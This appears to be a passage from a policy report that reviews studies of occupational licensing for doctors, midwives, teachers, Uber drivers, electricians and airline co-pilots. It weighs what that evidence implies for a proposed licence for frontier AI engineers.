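An average could also hide improvement among the weakest teachers, whom a licence is supposed to exclude. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) examined the whole range of teacher quality, using data from 1991 to 2007 and measuring quality by how selective teachers' colleges were. It found that stricter rules raised quality at the bottom of the range in secondary schools, without significantly lowering it in districts with many poor or minority pupils. This is the best result for licensing in the research on teachers, but it is only weak support for exams. Required university courses had a stronger link with quality than the subject exam did, according to a summary by NCTQ, an American organisation concerned with teacher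 quality. College selectivity is also a poor measure of good teaching, and employers can see it on a CV.

The effect of excluding candidates also depends on who replaces them. Deneault and Riehl (2025), in *Should States Reduce Teacher Licensing Requirements?*, studied the growth of for-profit teacher training in Texas. Teachers from these programmes had lower value-added than those with standard training, but they took jobs that schools would otherwise have given to uncertified teachers, whose value-added was lower still, so the net effect on pupils was zero. Comparing them only with teachers who had standard training would therefore overstate the benefit of stopping the programmes.

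### What a useful exam needs

These studies suggest that a licensing exam is useful only if competent practitioners agree on the answers. Examiners can expect a doctor to give aspirin for a heart attack because trials have shown that it works. Where experts disagree, an exam rewards candidates for sharing the examiners' opinions. Consistent marking does not solve this, because an exam can rank people the same way every time and still measure the wrong thing. On average, the 66 studies that Staudenmann and colleagues reviewed covered only about two of seven accepted criteria for a good exam.

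An exam's answers must also stay correct long enough to be useful. Internists' test results get worse the longer they have been out of training, and in 1990 their American board stopped issuing lifetime certificates. It also takes years to check whether an exam identifies safer practitioners. In the British study, the median gap between a doctor's first attempt at the initial hospital medicine exam and a first sanction was four and a half years. If an exam board for AI engineers had to wait that long to learn how well its questions had worked, the field would have changed a great deal by then. Questions about statistics, computer security or the design of experiments would stay relevant longer than questions about particular models, but there may not be enough agreed knowledge about AI safety to fill an exam.

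Finally, researchers need outcomes that are common enough to count and that they can trace to individual practitioners. In Pennsylvania, each patient had an attending physician, and 4,021 deaths were barely enough to detect the effect of exam scores. With a tenth as many deaths, the confidence interval would have been about three times as wide and would have included no effect. Researchers without such records may compare exams with each other instead, as did many of the studies in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (2016), a systematic review. Those studies found that people who did well in medical school exams also did well in later ones, which doesn't show that they were safer practitioners.

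Testing whether exam scores predict catastrophes would require data on thousands of them, so an AI licensing board could instead compare scores with more frequent mistakes, such as dangerous behaviour that an engineer's safety tests missed and a second team found. It would still need evidence that engineers who make fewer of these mistakes are also less likely to cause a catastrophe.

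## Medicine: stricter entry against fewer practitioners

Even an exam that identifies safer doctors can harm patients if it leaves too few doctors to treat them. The second premise is that stricter entry improves outcomes even after accounting for this harm. The evidence is strongest in medicine, where researchers can count both deaths and patients treated, but the findings are mixed. American laws that required midwives to have a licence in the early 20th century reduced deaths in childbirth. In Chile, a higher pass mark for doctors would slightly lower hospital death rates, but hospitals would treat fewer patients.

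### A model of the trade-off

Atal, Larroucau and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Occupational Licensing and the Quantity-Quality Trade-Off*, start from a simple model. Each doctor has a true quality that nobody can observe directly. A doctor's exam score equals this quality plus random error, such as luck with the questions. The government licenses everyone who scores above a threshold, and a hospital's results depend on how many doctors it has and how good they are on average:

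ln Y = a × ln L + b × Q

Here Y is an outcome such as patients' survival, L is the number of doctors, and Q is their average quality. The numbers a and b measure how much Y depends on L and Q. A higher threshold lowers L and raises Q.

The gain in quality depends on how far the doctors at the threshold fall below the average, and on how much of that gap is real. Suppose that the pass mark is 51, successful candidates average 65, and 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflects true quality. Doctors who only just pass score 14 points below average, but are really only about 11 points worse. If a higher threshold removes 1 per cent of doctors, all of them near the old pass mark, average quality rises by about 0.11 points. The government should raise the threshold only if

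accuracy × (average passing score − threshold) > a / b

The right-hand side is the improvement in quality needed to make up for having fewer doctors. If the exam is very inaccurate, the people it excludes are nearly as good as the people it admits, so patients have fewer doctors and quality improves little. *Physicians' Occupational Licensing Simulation*, a tool on Larroucau's website, lets readers try different thresholds.

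### Chile's wave of migrant doctors

Since 2009, doctors in Chile have had to pass a national exam before they can treat publicly insured patients, who make up about 80 per cent of the population. The main part has 180 multiple-choice questions, and the pass mark is 51 out of 100. Passing also validates a foreign medical degree. Between 2009 and 2018 the number of candidates rose fivefold, mostly because of migration, and the pass rate fell from 92 to 58 per cent. Over the same period, the number of people who passed by less than five points rose from 70 to 856.

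Public hospitals had about 50 per cent more full-time doctors in 2018 than in 2011, but the doctors' average exam score fell. The overall death rate hardly changed. The extra doctors may have prevented some deaths while the lower quality caused others, or neither may have mattered much. To find out, Atal and colleagues needed hospitals where the number and quality of doctors had changed by different amounts for reasons unrelated to the hospitals' own performance.

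The researchers relied on migrants' tendency to work where people from the same region already work. If many more doctors from one region pass the exam, hospitals that already employ doctors from there should gain the most. For each region, the researchers multiplied the growth in successful candidates by the region's share of a hospital's doctors a year earlier. They then added up the results to predict how much the hospital's staff would grow. They predicted changes in quality in the same way, using changes in candidates' average scores. Economists call such predictions shift-share instruments, and they are useful because they depend on migration rather than on other factors, such as a good manager who both recruits more doctors and improves care.

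The method fails if migration also changed hospitals in other ways. The researchers found no matching rise in the share of other foreign health workers, and the migration shocks did not predict hospitals' earlier staffing or patients. Doctors who qualified before 2009 had no exam scores, so the researchers estimated them from the scores of other doctors at the same hospital and from the same region, which remains a weakness.

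Across 176 public hospitals, having 1 per cent fewer doctors raised the in-hospital death rate by 0.55 per cent, and lowering doctors' average quality by one standard deviation raised it by 21 per cent. The 21 per cent is much larger than the 6 per cent difference between Pennsylvania doctors, but it concerns all of a hospital's doctors at once and corrects for error in the scores. Both effects came mainly from the fifth of patients with the most dangerous conditions. The number of patients treated rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of doctors, and doctors' quality had no detectable effect on it.

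### What a higher pass mark would do

Atal and colleagues estimate that a threshold high enough to cut the number of doctors by 10 per cent would raise average quality by 0.32 standard deviations. Combining this with their other estimates gives the effect on deaths:

| Change | Calculation | Effect on the in-hospital death rate |
|---|---|---:|
| 10 per cent fewer doctors | 10 × 0.55 | +5.5% |
| Quality 0.32 standard deviations higher | 0.32 × 21 | −6.7% |
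| Net effect | | −1.2% |

The hospital would also treat about 10 per cent fewer patients. An average hospital in the study admitted 5,600 patients a year, of whom 3.3 per cent died. After the change, about 550 people would no longer get a hospital bed, and of the 5,050 or so still admitted, about two fewer would die.

The death rate includes only patients who were admitted. If more than about one in 275 of the people who lost a place died because of it, the higher pass mark would increase total deaths. This is a concern in Chile, where an estimated 40,000 people a year die while on a waiting list, although treatment would not have saved all of them. Atal and colleagues calculate that the harm from lost access would outweigh the lives saved in hospital if an extra admission were worth more than about $12,000, or 1.6 times the annual minimum wage.

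Even the fall in the death rate depends on how accurate the exam is. Quality has to rise by 0.26 standard deviations to make up for losing 10 per cent of doctors, and it rises by 0.32. If the exam were a fifth less accurate and nothing else changed, the benefit would disappear. If it were half as accurate, the death rate would rise by about 2 per cent. An exam for AI engineers would probably be less accurate than a medical exam, because experts agree on fewer of the answers.

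A realistic reform would have a much smaller effect than the illustrative 10 per cent cut, because existing doctors keep their licences and many new ones work outside public hospitals. In 2018, raising the pass mark by a tenth, to about 56, would have reduced the death rate by about 0.1 per cent and the number of patients treated by 0.5 per cent. All these figures come from the July 2025 version of the study. *Physicians' Occupational Licensing and the Quantity-Quality Trade-off* (Atal, Larroucau and colleagues, 2026) is a new version from October 2026, and the estimates may have changed.

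Retakes weaken the effect further. Of the candidates who failed their first attempt in 2013, 83 per cent had passed by 2018. The researchers simulated a pass mark of 56 from 2013 onwards. At first, 69.4 per cent of candidates would have passed instead of 79.2 per cent, a gap of 9.8 percentage points. By 2018 the gap would have shrunk to 4.1 points, and the effects on hospitals to roughly 70 per cent of their original size.

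Candidates who retake the exam seem to improve mostly at taking it. In the model, practice accounts for a gain of nearly 10 points on the second attempt, and the researchers found no sign that people who narrowly failed and retook the exam became better doctors. The average foreign-trained candidate had an estimated true quality of 46 points, below the pass mark, but could expect to score about 56 on the second attempt. As with the Texas teaching exam, a higher pass mark delays some people instead of excluding them. Limiting retakes would make the exam stricter but would also exclude more good candidates who had a bad day.

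### Midwives in the early 20th century

In Chile, the question is how strict an existing licence should be, whereas *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) examines the introduction of a licence for American midwives where there had been none. At the start of the 20th century, midwives attended around 40 per cent of American births. Nearly all births took place at home, with a single doctor or midwife responsible for the mother and baby, so the effect of midwives' training on deaths is easier to trace than it would be in a modern hospital. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births, around half of them from puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could spread on their hands.

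Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began requiring midwives to have a licence. Some requirements were very light. Mississippi had no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California, Washington and Wisconsin required both a midwifery school diploma and an exam. Wisconsin's exam had 12 questions, including one on how to tell whether the baby was in a normal position.

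Many laws also limited what midwives could do. Several states prohibited forceps and drugs, and New York, Maryland and West Virginia banned vaginal examinations. New Jersey and Washington required the midwife to call a doctor if labour became abnormal. A health official in South Carolina wrote that training there consisted "principally of what not to do", along with simple rules of cleanliness.

Anderson and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with records of maternal deaths from before and after the law for 18 states. Their model adjusted for the population's age, race and urbanisation, the number of doctors, other health laws, and deaths from typhoid and some forms of tuberculosis, used as proxies for water and milk quality. It also allowed each state its own long-term trend.

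Licensing midwives reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8 per cent, or about 50 deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended only some births, so if all the benefit went to their patients, a 7 per cent fall overall implies a fall of about 18 per cent among those patients. A separate analysis of 539 towns and cities between 1900 and 1917 gave a reduction of 6.7 per cent after allowing for local trends. The evidence that infant deaths also fell was weaker.

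Several checks support this result. Deaths were not already falling faster in the states that were about to introduce a licence. Deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall, which suggests that a general improvement in hygiene was not responsible. Deaths also did not rise in categories such as kidney disease, where doctors and midwives sometimes hid maternal deaths. The effect was larger in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly, and in states with large Black populations, where more mothers used midwives. An unrecorded reform could still explain part of the fall, but it would have to fit all of these patterns.

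The lightest laws, which usually required only some basic instruction from a nurse or health officer, reduced deaths by about 5 per cent. Laws that required an exam reduced them by almost the same amount. Laws that required a diploma had a larger effect, but the difference could be due to chance. Compulsory training and clear prohibitions may therefore have mattered more than screening. The study cannot show whether free voluntary classes would have done as well.

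The number of women who reported being midwives in the census did not fall after the laws and may have risen slightly. This suggests that patients gained better care without losing many trained midwives. But the census missed many untrained women who helped at one or two births a year, and nobody knows how many stopped.

Doctors had campaigned for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. They blamed midwives for puerperal fever, even though studies at the time found that more mothers died when a doctor attended than when a trained midwife did. Friedman and Stigler described this kind of self-interested lobbying, but the laws it produced still saved lives.

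Later licences for midwives had different effects, partly because many of them let more people practise. Kiser (2024), in *Provider Choice, Home Births, and Health Outcomes*, examined American states that began to license midwives without nursing degrees between 1993 and 2019, many of which had previously banned them. Home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. The mothers who switched were mostly college-educated and had low-risk pregnancies. Midwives today can also send patients to hospitals that are far safer than any in 1910.

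Tightening an existing licence has usually achieved less than introducing one. Anderson and colleagues describe a study by Kleiner and Kudrle that compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits. Recruits who had grown up in states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the others, though there was evidence that strict rules raised the price of basic dental care.

### Doctors who move to another country

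A strict licence could even lower quality if it discourages the best candidates. Kugler and Sauer (2005), in *Doctors without Borders?*, argue that this happened in Israel. About 12,500 doctors arrived from the Soviet Union and its successor states between October 1989 and August 1993, almost doubling the potential supply of doctors. Most of those with under 20 years' experience had to pass an exam, usually after a six-month preparation course that required a prior six-month course in medical language. Those with more experience worked under observation for six months and then received a licence almost automatically. In a 1994 survey of 731 of these immigrants, 73 per cent of the exam group had obtained a licence, compared with 89 per cent of the observation group.

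Immigrants with a licence earned about twice as much as those without one. Kugler and Sauer used the 20-year rule to separate the effect of the licence from differences between the people who obtained it. After adjusting for experience, the rule made a licence easier to get for reasons unrelated to a doctor's talent. This method gave a much larger effect, a 180 to 340 per cent increase in earnings. They conclude that the doctors who obtained licences would have earned less in other jobs than those who did not. In their model, the most able immigrants give up the most pay while they retrain, so they are more likely to leave medicine. Stricter requirements would then lower the average quality of the doctors who remain.

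This is weak evidence about patients' safety because Kugler and Sauer had no data on patients, and a doctor who could earn a good salary as a teacher or technician is not necessarily better at medicine. The larger estimate also applies only to people who obtained a licence because they did not have to take the exam, and who may have had more to gain than most. Still, the mechanism is plausible for AI engineers, who have many well-paid alternatives. Frontier AI developers could reduce the problem by paying staff their full salaries while they studied, whereas the Soviet doctors on the preparation course received only minimal income support from the Israeli government.

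Chen (2025), in *Quality and Location Choice of Immigrant Doctors*, finds that immigrant doctors in the United States are at least as good as their American-trained colleagues. Chen analysed 29 million emergency visits between 2010 and 2019 by older and disabled patients with public Medicare insurance. A visit had a bad outcome if the patient returned to an emergency department within five days, was admitted to hospital 6 to 60 days later, or died within 60 days. About 26 per cent of visits had a bad outcome. Hospitals may give some doctors easier cases, so Chen compared days when a larger or smaller share of the doctors on duty were immigrants. Treatment by an immigrant doctor reduced the rate of bad outcomes by 0.17 percentage points, a relative reduction of 0.65 per cent. Immigrant doctors were also more likely to work in areas with a shortage of doctors.

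These immigrants had all passed American licensing exams, and nearly all had repeated several years of hospital training in the United States. Their good results might mean the requirements work well, or that the requirements are so strict that they exclude many immigrants who would be as good as American doctors. In Chile, where entry was easier, foreign-trained candidates scored well below local ones, so the American result does not show that a country could safely drop its requirements.

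Training places, as well as exams, limit the number of doctors. Gottlieb and Nicholson (2026), in *Physician Competition*, point to caps on places in American medical schools and hospital training, especially in the best-paid specialties. If there are too few places, a shortage can persist even when enough candidates pass their exams. An AI licence that required years of supervised work could have the same problem, because only a few companies train frontier models and could offer that experience.

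### Nurse practitioners and licences that cross state lines

Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who do some of the same work as doctors. Many American states restrict what they may do without a doctor, and economists have used these rules to test whether stricter licensing protects patients. Anderson and colleagues summarise two such studies. In 2016, Kleiner and colleagues found that banning nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs was not associated with infant mortality, but raised the price of routine check-ups for children. Few infant deaths are related to those prescriptions, so infant mortality is not a very sensitive test. In 2017, Markowitz and colleagues studied nurse-midwives, whose work affects births directly. They found no evidence that supervision by a doctor improved birth weight or reduced injuries, though it made caesarean sections more likely.

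*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2026) found that doctors' longer training makes a difference on average. It compared doctors with nurse practitioners in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals, where patients were assigned almost at random. Nurse practitioners used more resources, and more of their patients had a preventable hospital stay within 30 days. The gap depended on how complex and severe the case was. But quality varied more within each profession than between them, and a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would perform better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 per cent of the time.

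If the two professions were equally good, that figure would be 50 per cent. A hospital can therefore learn something from the type of licence, but much less than from a record of the person's own results. The comparison also assumes that a doctor is available. If patients would otherwise face a long wait, they may be better off seeing a nurse practitioner, even if a doctor would have been better.

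Some rules reduce supply without testing anyone's skill. American nurses all take the same national exam, but they need another licence to work in a state outside the Nurse Licensure Compact, an agreement between 30 states in 2020. The paperwork can take several weeks. *The Mortality Effects of Interstate Licensing Barriers to Mobility* (Mehta, 2026) compared neighbouring counties on either side of the compact's borders during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the first half of 2020, deaths per person rose by 6 per cent in counties outside the compact relative to their neighbours inside it, or about 14 extra deaths per 100,000 people. The gap closed later in the year, after states had temporarily waived their licensing rules. The virus spread at different times in different places, which may explain some of this pattern, although comparing neighbouring counties reduces the problem.

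Doctors face similar barriers. In *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, Oh and Kleiner (2025) found that the proportion of people with a personal doctor or other regular healthcare provider rose by 6 percentage points after some states agreed to recognise licences from elsewhere. They measured access to care, not patients' health. These results support a single national licence for AI engineers over separate state ones, since a second application would add delay without further checking their skill.

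### When stricter entry helps

The midwifery laws had several advantages that most licensing reforms lack. Many midwives had no training, so a short course could improve their work greatly. Effective precautions, such as washing hands and calling for help early, were already known, and they were cheap and easy to teach. Deaths were common enough that even a modest improvement saved many lives. Because the requirements were usually light, they probably discouraged few competent people. In Chile, by contrast, every candidate already had a medical degree, and the gain from excluding the weakest was barely larger than the loss.

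Frontier AI resembles the midwives' case in how serious the harm could be, but not in the other respects. The leading companies already choose their engineers from many able applicants, and nobody has a simple procedure that reliably makes a powerful model safe. A licensing scheme could still teach and enforce well-understood precautions, such as isolating a model from the internet during a dangerous test. The midwifery results suggest that a short course and a few firm prohibitions might achieve much of what a difficult exam would, while losing fewer staff.

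Having fewer practitioners would also affect the public less predictably in AI than in medicine. A hospital that loses doctors treats fewer patients, which is clearly a loss. A frontier developer that lost engineers might release new models more slowly, which could make the public safer, or it might keep to its schedule and assign fewer people to testing.

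## Trades, drivers and pilots: where licensing shows little effect

Licensing has achieved less in driving and the trades than in midwifery. Researchers who compared licensed with unlicensed drivers, manicurists or tree trimmers have mostly found little or no difference in the quality of their work. This counts against the second premise, that stricter entry improves outcomes even after supply falls. But most of these studies measured customer satisfaction, whereas governments license electricians and pilots mainly to prevent accidents, which are much harder to study.

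### Uber drivers

In some places, an Uber passenger may get either a licensed or an unlicensed driver for the same trip. Uber's app mainly sends the closest driver, licensed or not, so chance largely decides which kind a passenger gets. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare licensed and unlicensed drivers on passengers' star ratings and on how often they braked or accelerated hard, measured from electronic driving data.

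The study covers drivers in New Jersey and Houston. To get a licence in New York City, Uber drivers must take a defensive driving course, a class on wheelchair-accessible vehicles and a 24-hour course on driving for hire, and pass a fingerprint background check, at a total cost of at least $2,000. Drivers based in New Jersey don't need this licence, but drivers from both places can pick up passengers in New Jersey. In Houston, drivers needed a fingerprint check and a city licence until May 2017, when a new Texas law overrode the city's rules and allowed unlicensed drivers to work.

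Hall and colleagues found no consistent evidence that licensing improved drivers' ratings or how they drove. In Houston, drivers who joined after deregulation were indistinguishable on both measures from those licensed before it, although the two groups differed greatly in age and experience.

The results were less consistent in an earlier version, Hicks's 2022 doctoral dissertation, which studied the same places. In New Jersey, licensed drivers received lower ratings than unlicensed ones but braked and accelerated hard less often. In Houston, both differences were reversed. The US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, CLEAR, reviewed the dissertation in May 2026 (*Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*). It rated the causal evidence as low in both places because the licensed and unlicensed drivers differed in other ways that could explain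 the results.

Random dispatch gives both kinds of driver similar passengers, but the drivers may still differ in ways other than licensing. New York drivers may brake more gently because they spend their days in heavy traffic, and may get lower ratings in New Jersey because they don't know the roads.

The differences were also small. According to an early draft from 2017 by Hall and colleagues, unlicensed drivers in the New Jersey data averaged about 4.77 stars, and licensed drivers averaged about 0.05 stars less. Around 7.2 per cent of unlicensed drivers' braking was hard, and the figure for licensed drivers was 0.4 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative difference of between 5 and 6 per cent. One passage in the draft says the opposite about braking, but its tables agree with CLEAR's account. The licence might be worthwhile if crashes fell by as much, but nobody knows whether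 they did.

The draft's result from Seattle and Tacoma is more encouraging. New Uber drivers there had to take a four-hour online course in defensive driving within 60 days of starting. The researchers compared them with drivers in Portland, Oregon, where the course was not required. Drivers who had completed the course were less likely to have a safety incident, according to insurance data and reports to Uber from drivers and passengers, but they braked and accelerated hard no less often. The drivers who stayed long enough to take the course may have been safer anyway, though the model adjusted for how long they had been driving for Uber. If the result is right, it suggests that a short course can help, as it did with midwives, and that hard braking is a poor substitute for a count of accidents.

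Ratings are an even cruder measure, because passengers gave five stars on nearly 86 per cent of rated American trips and one star on less than 2 per cent. Ratings and braking also don't cover everything that a licence is for. Cities fingerprint drivers to keep out people with criminal records, and a study of braking cannot show whether this prevents assaults.

Hall worked for Uber at the time of the draft, and Uber would benefit from looser rules. According to the draft, however, Hicks and Kleiner were not under contract with the company. More importantly, Uber already did its own background checks and collected a rating after most trips, so the study measures what a licence adds to a company's own screening and monitoring. An entry exam for staff at frontier AI developers might likewise add little to what the developers already do.

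### Home repairs, haircuts and tree trimming

People hiring someone to work on their homes seem to take little notice of licences. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied an online platform where customers post jobs and professionals offer to do them. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to *Research*, a JLC article for the building trade. Customers' choices depended more on a professional's reviews than on whether the platform had verified a licence. Farronato and colleagues also compared states in a 2020 version of the study and found that stricter licensing rules went with higher prices but not with better ratings or more repeat use of the platform.

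Larsen and his colleagues also surveyed people who had recently hired someone for home improvements. *Raising Barriers, Not Quality* (Sweetland and Carpenter, 2022) reports that when asked for up to three reasons for their choice, 13 per cent mentioned reviews and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned a licence. This is good evidence that licences do little to guide customers who can read reviews, but weaker evidence about safety. A householder can see whether an electrician was punctual and tidy, but even after the job is done may not know about a loose connection behind the wall that will start a fire in ten years.

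Sweetland and Carpenter wrote their study for the Institute for Justice, an American law firm that campaigns and litigates against occupational licensing. They compared businesses' average ratings on the review site Yelp on either side of state borders. For interior designers, locksmiths, manicurists and tree trimmers, one state required a licence and its neighbour did not. For barbers and cosmetologists, both states required a licence but one had stricter rules. In eight of the nine comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference. In the ninth, tree trimmers in Virginia, which did not license them, had better ratings than those in Maryland, which did.

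The institute has an interest in the result, which is a reason to check the study, and parts of it are shaky. The gap for tree trimmers was about 1.2 stars after adjusting for local population, education and income, but less than half a star before, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. Nine comparisons would also have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" difference by luck if they were independent and licensing had no effect. The institute's publications are inconsistent about which differences were significant. In *Discussion*, a web version of one chapter, the significant results are for cosmetologists in New York, who had better ratings than those in Connecticut and New Jersey, where the rules were stricter. In neither version did the state with stricter licensing have significantly better ratings.

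The institute also cites research on accountancy, which has more in common with AI engineering. When American states began to require an extra year of education for certified public accountants, the number of first-time exam candidates fell by 15 per cent. Those who qualified under the new rule were no better, judging by how soon they were promoted and how long they stayed in their jobs. The rule had deterred able candidates as well as weak ones, perhaps because able people had more to lose by spending another year at university. Kugler and Sauer proposed the same mechanism for Soviet doctors in Israel.

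Many states have recently cut training requirements for cosmetologists, which allows a test in the opposite direction. *The trade-offs of changing occupational licensing requirements* (Cramer and Narayan, 2026), a December article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, looks at Wisconsin, which reduced compulsory training by 250 hours. The number of safety-related disciplinary actions appears not to have changed. The article also cites two multi-state studies, which found that such cuts lowered the cost of training and increased the number of graduates.

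Wisconsin's result suggests that the last 250 hours of training did little for safety, but it does not show that the rest was useless. Most of the state's cosmetologists had trained under the old rules, so even a large drop in newcomers' skills would have had little immediate effect on the total number of disciplinary actions. That number also depends partly on how many customers complain and how actively the board investigates, so it could stay steady even if standards changed.

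### Electricians

An electrician's mistake can kill a neighbour or a later owner of the house, neither of whom chose the electrician. Electrical work is therefore a better test of the third-party argument for licensing than hairdressing or interior design.

Strict rules could make this danger worse. *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (Carroll and Gaston, 1981) is the usual source for the claim that more people are electrocuted where licensing makes electricians scarce, because householders do their own wiring. The mechanism is plausible, and it resembles the trade-off between quality and access in Chile's hospitals. But the link could have other causes. Rural states might have fewer electricians per person and also older wiring, more farm machinery and longer journeys to hospital.

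In *Life, limbs, and licensing*, Kleiner and Park (2014) used changes in state laws between 1992 and 2007 to study how licensing affects electricians' safety at work. They used confidential government records of injuries and deaths, and controlled for permanent differences between states. They found no systematic effect of licensing on injuries, on how long injured electricians were off work, or on deaths.

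Kleiner and Park's evidence on deaths is very imprecise, however. In their simplest model, state licensing was associated with 0.85 fewer deaths a year per 10,000 electricians, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.6 fewer to 0.9 more. The actual death rate was about 1.8 per 10,000 full-time electricians in 1995 and 0.9 in 2000, according to *Electricians*, a page of construction safety statistics. The interval is therefore consistent with licences preventing every death or making deaths much more common. When Kleiner and Park accounted separately for local licences, the estimate was almost exactly zero, but the interval still ran from about 1 fewer death to 1 more.

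One reason is that few laws changed. The number of states with a state-level licence rose from 38 to 45. Four of the seven states that added one already had local licences, and two of the seven introduced their state licence only in 2007, the last year of the study.

The results on injuries are also hard to interpret, because their direction changed between two analyses of the same records, and it would be unwise to rely on either. In the later analysis, states with more licensing requirements reported more injuries, which Kleiner and Park suggest could be because licensing led to better record-keeping. In an earlier report that also covered plumbers, *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction* (2010), they wrote that their most rigorous tests showed some reduction in injury rates.

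Both studies also counted only electricians' own injuries and deaths, not harm to the public, whom a government might license electricians to protect. A licence might prevent house fires without making electricians any safer, because preventing fires and avoiding injury at work take partly different skills. An electrician who always switches off the power before starting work is protected from electrocution, but may still cause a fire by fitting the wrong cable.

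Rules about how electrical work is done may have protected electricians more than licensing did. Deaths and injuries fell sharply in 1996, shortly after the federal safety regulator introduced standards that limited work on live circuits and encouraged aerial lifts in place of stepladders. Construction safety researchers cited by Kleiner and Park attribute the decline partly to these standards. There was no comparison group, so the evidence is only suggestive. A clear advantage of a safety standard over a new licence is that it applies at once to everyone already doing the job.

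### How many accidents a study needs

Suppose that a licence reduces accidents by 7.5 per cent, about as much as the midwifery laws reduced deaths in childbirth. Researchers count the accidents in two equally large groups of workers, one with the licence and one without. Both counts vary by chance, and the standard error of the difference between them is roughly the square root of their sum. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent significance level, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance). If the unlicensed group has N accidents, the licensed group has 0.925N, so

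0.075 × N = 2.8 × √(1.925 × N)

The required numbers are about 2,680 accidents in the unlicensed group and 2,480 in the licensed group, or roughly 2,600 in each. Larger effects can be detected with far fewer accidents, since doubling the effect cuts the number required to roughly a quarter. The table compares these numbers with electricians' deaths at work in the United States, which totaled 671 between 1992 and 2001, or about 67 a year.

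| Reduction in accidents | Accidents needed in both groups together | Years needed at 67 deaths a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.5% | 5,160 | 77 |
| 15% | 1,190 | 18 |
| 30% | 250 | 4 |
| 50% | 70 | 1 |

The last column assumes that half of the country's electricians are licensed and that they are otherwise like the unlicensed half. Real studies are much less efficient. Kleiner and Park had 16 years of data, but because only seven states introduced a state licence, they could not have reliably detected even a 15 per cent reduction. Including other workers helps, but not enough. McCann, Hunting and colleagues (2003), in *Causes of Electrical Deaths and Injuries Among Construction Workers*, counted 1,019 electrical deaths among all American construction workers from 1992 to 1998. At that rate, it would still take 35 years to reach 5,160 deaths.

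A licence could therefore be worthwhile even if studies find no effect on deaths. A 7.5 per cent reduction would save about five electricians a year, too few for a study of this kind to detect. The research on midwives could detect an effect of this size only because deaths were so common. There were 700 deaths per 100,000 births, so about 370,000 births were enough to produce 2,600 deaths.

The Uber study had the same limitation despite its size. The New Jersey data in the early draft covered 1.46 million trips. If, hypothetically, one trip in 100,000 ended in a serious crash, the data would contain about 15 serious crashes. But the researchers had braking data for nearly every trip and ratings for about half of them, so they could measure a difference of a twentieth of a star. Their finding that licences made little difference to ratings is therefore much more secure than any conclusion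 about crashes.

These results are fairly strong evidence against licensing workers to protect customers from disappointing service. Researchers studying several occupations mostly found no such benefit, though some had enough data to detect a small one. The evidence on third-party harm is much weaker, because hardly anyone has measured it. Since preventing that harm is the main reason for licensing AI engineers, the studies of ratings weaken the case less than their number suggests. But they don't support it either, and anyone who wants to impose a burdensome requirement should have positive evidence of its benefits.

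### The 1,500-hour rule for co-pilots

Airline crashes are so rare that even a large benefit from stricter licensing could be impossible to detect. In February 2009 a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Congress responded by tightening the requirements for co-pilots, who had previously needed a commercial pilot's certificate (in effect, a licence), which took about 250 hours of flying. Since 2013 they have needed an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours, or fewer for former military pilots and graduates of approved aviation degrees.

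The rule would not have kept either Colgan pilot out of the cockpit, since both had flown well over 1,500 hours. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain responded to a warning that the plane was about to stall by pulling back on the controls, when he should have lowered the nose. More hours might make such mistakes less likely, but many pilots build up their hours by teaching beginners in small planes, which is not much like flying an airliner with a crew.

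Pilots' unions defend the rule and point to the airlines' excellent safety record since it took effect. Regional airlines, which hire most new co-pilots, reply that it has made pilots scarcer without making them better. They also point to Europe, where co-pilots can start work with roughly 200 hours and more of their training is designed for airline flying. The safety record is weak evidence for the rule because the improvement began earlier: no American passenger airline had a fatal crash in the four and a half years between the Colgan accident and the start of the rule. The same reforms also introduced a course for new airline pilots that includes simulator training in stalls, and new limits on working hours followed soon after. Crashes are too rare for crash counts to separate the effects of these changes.

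The European comparison does not settle the matter either, because two safety records can both look nearly perfect while one system is twice as dangerous as the other. If the rule has reduced flights to small towns, it may even have led to more deaths, because some travellers will have driven instead, and driving is far more dangerous per mile.

Besides crashes, aviation regulators can study the minor errors and near misses that airlines record, which are much more common, and examiners can watch a pilot handle a simulated stall. Stalls are a known cause of crashes, so requiring pilots to recover from one is clearly connected to safety, while the safety benefit of the 1,500th hour of flying is largely guesswork. A licensing board for AI engineers would also have to choose between requiring years of experience, which would be easy to count, and testing specific skills, which it would have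 better grounds for doing.

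## Engineering: personal sign-off, and the attempts to license software engineers

Pilots and taxi drivers need a licence to do their jobs. Most American engineers don't, but a licensed engineer must approve the plans for certain projects, such as bridges and dams, and answer for them personally. Sharma's proposal for AI uses this idea. Personal sign-off could improve safety in a way an exam can't, by giving one person a strong reason to check the work. But there is little evidence on whether it prevents accidents, and American attempts to license software engineers largely failed.

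### How engineering licences work

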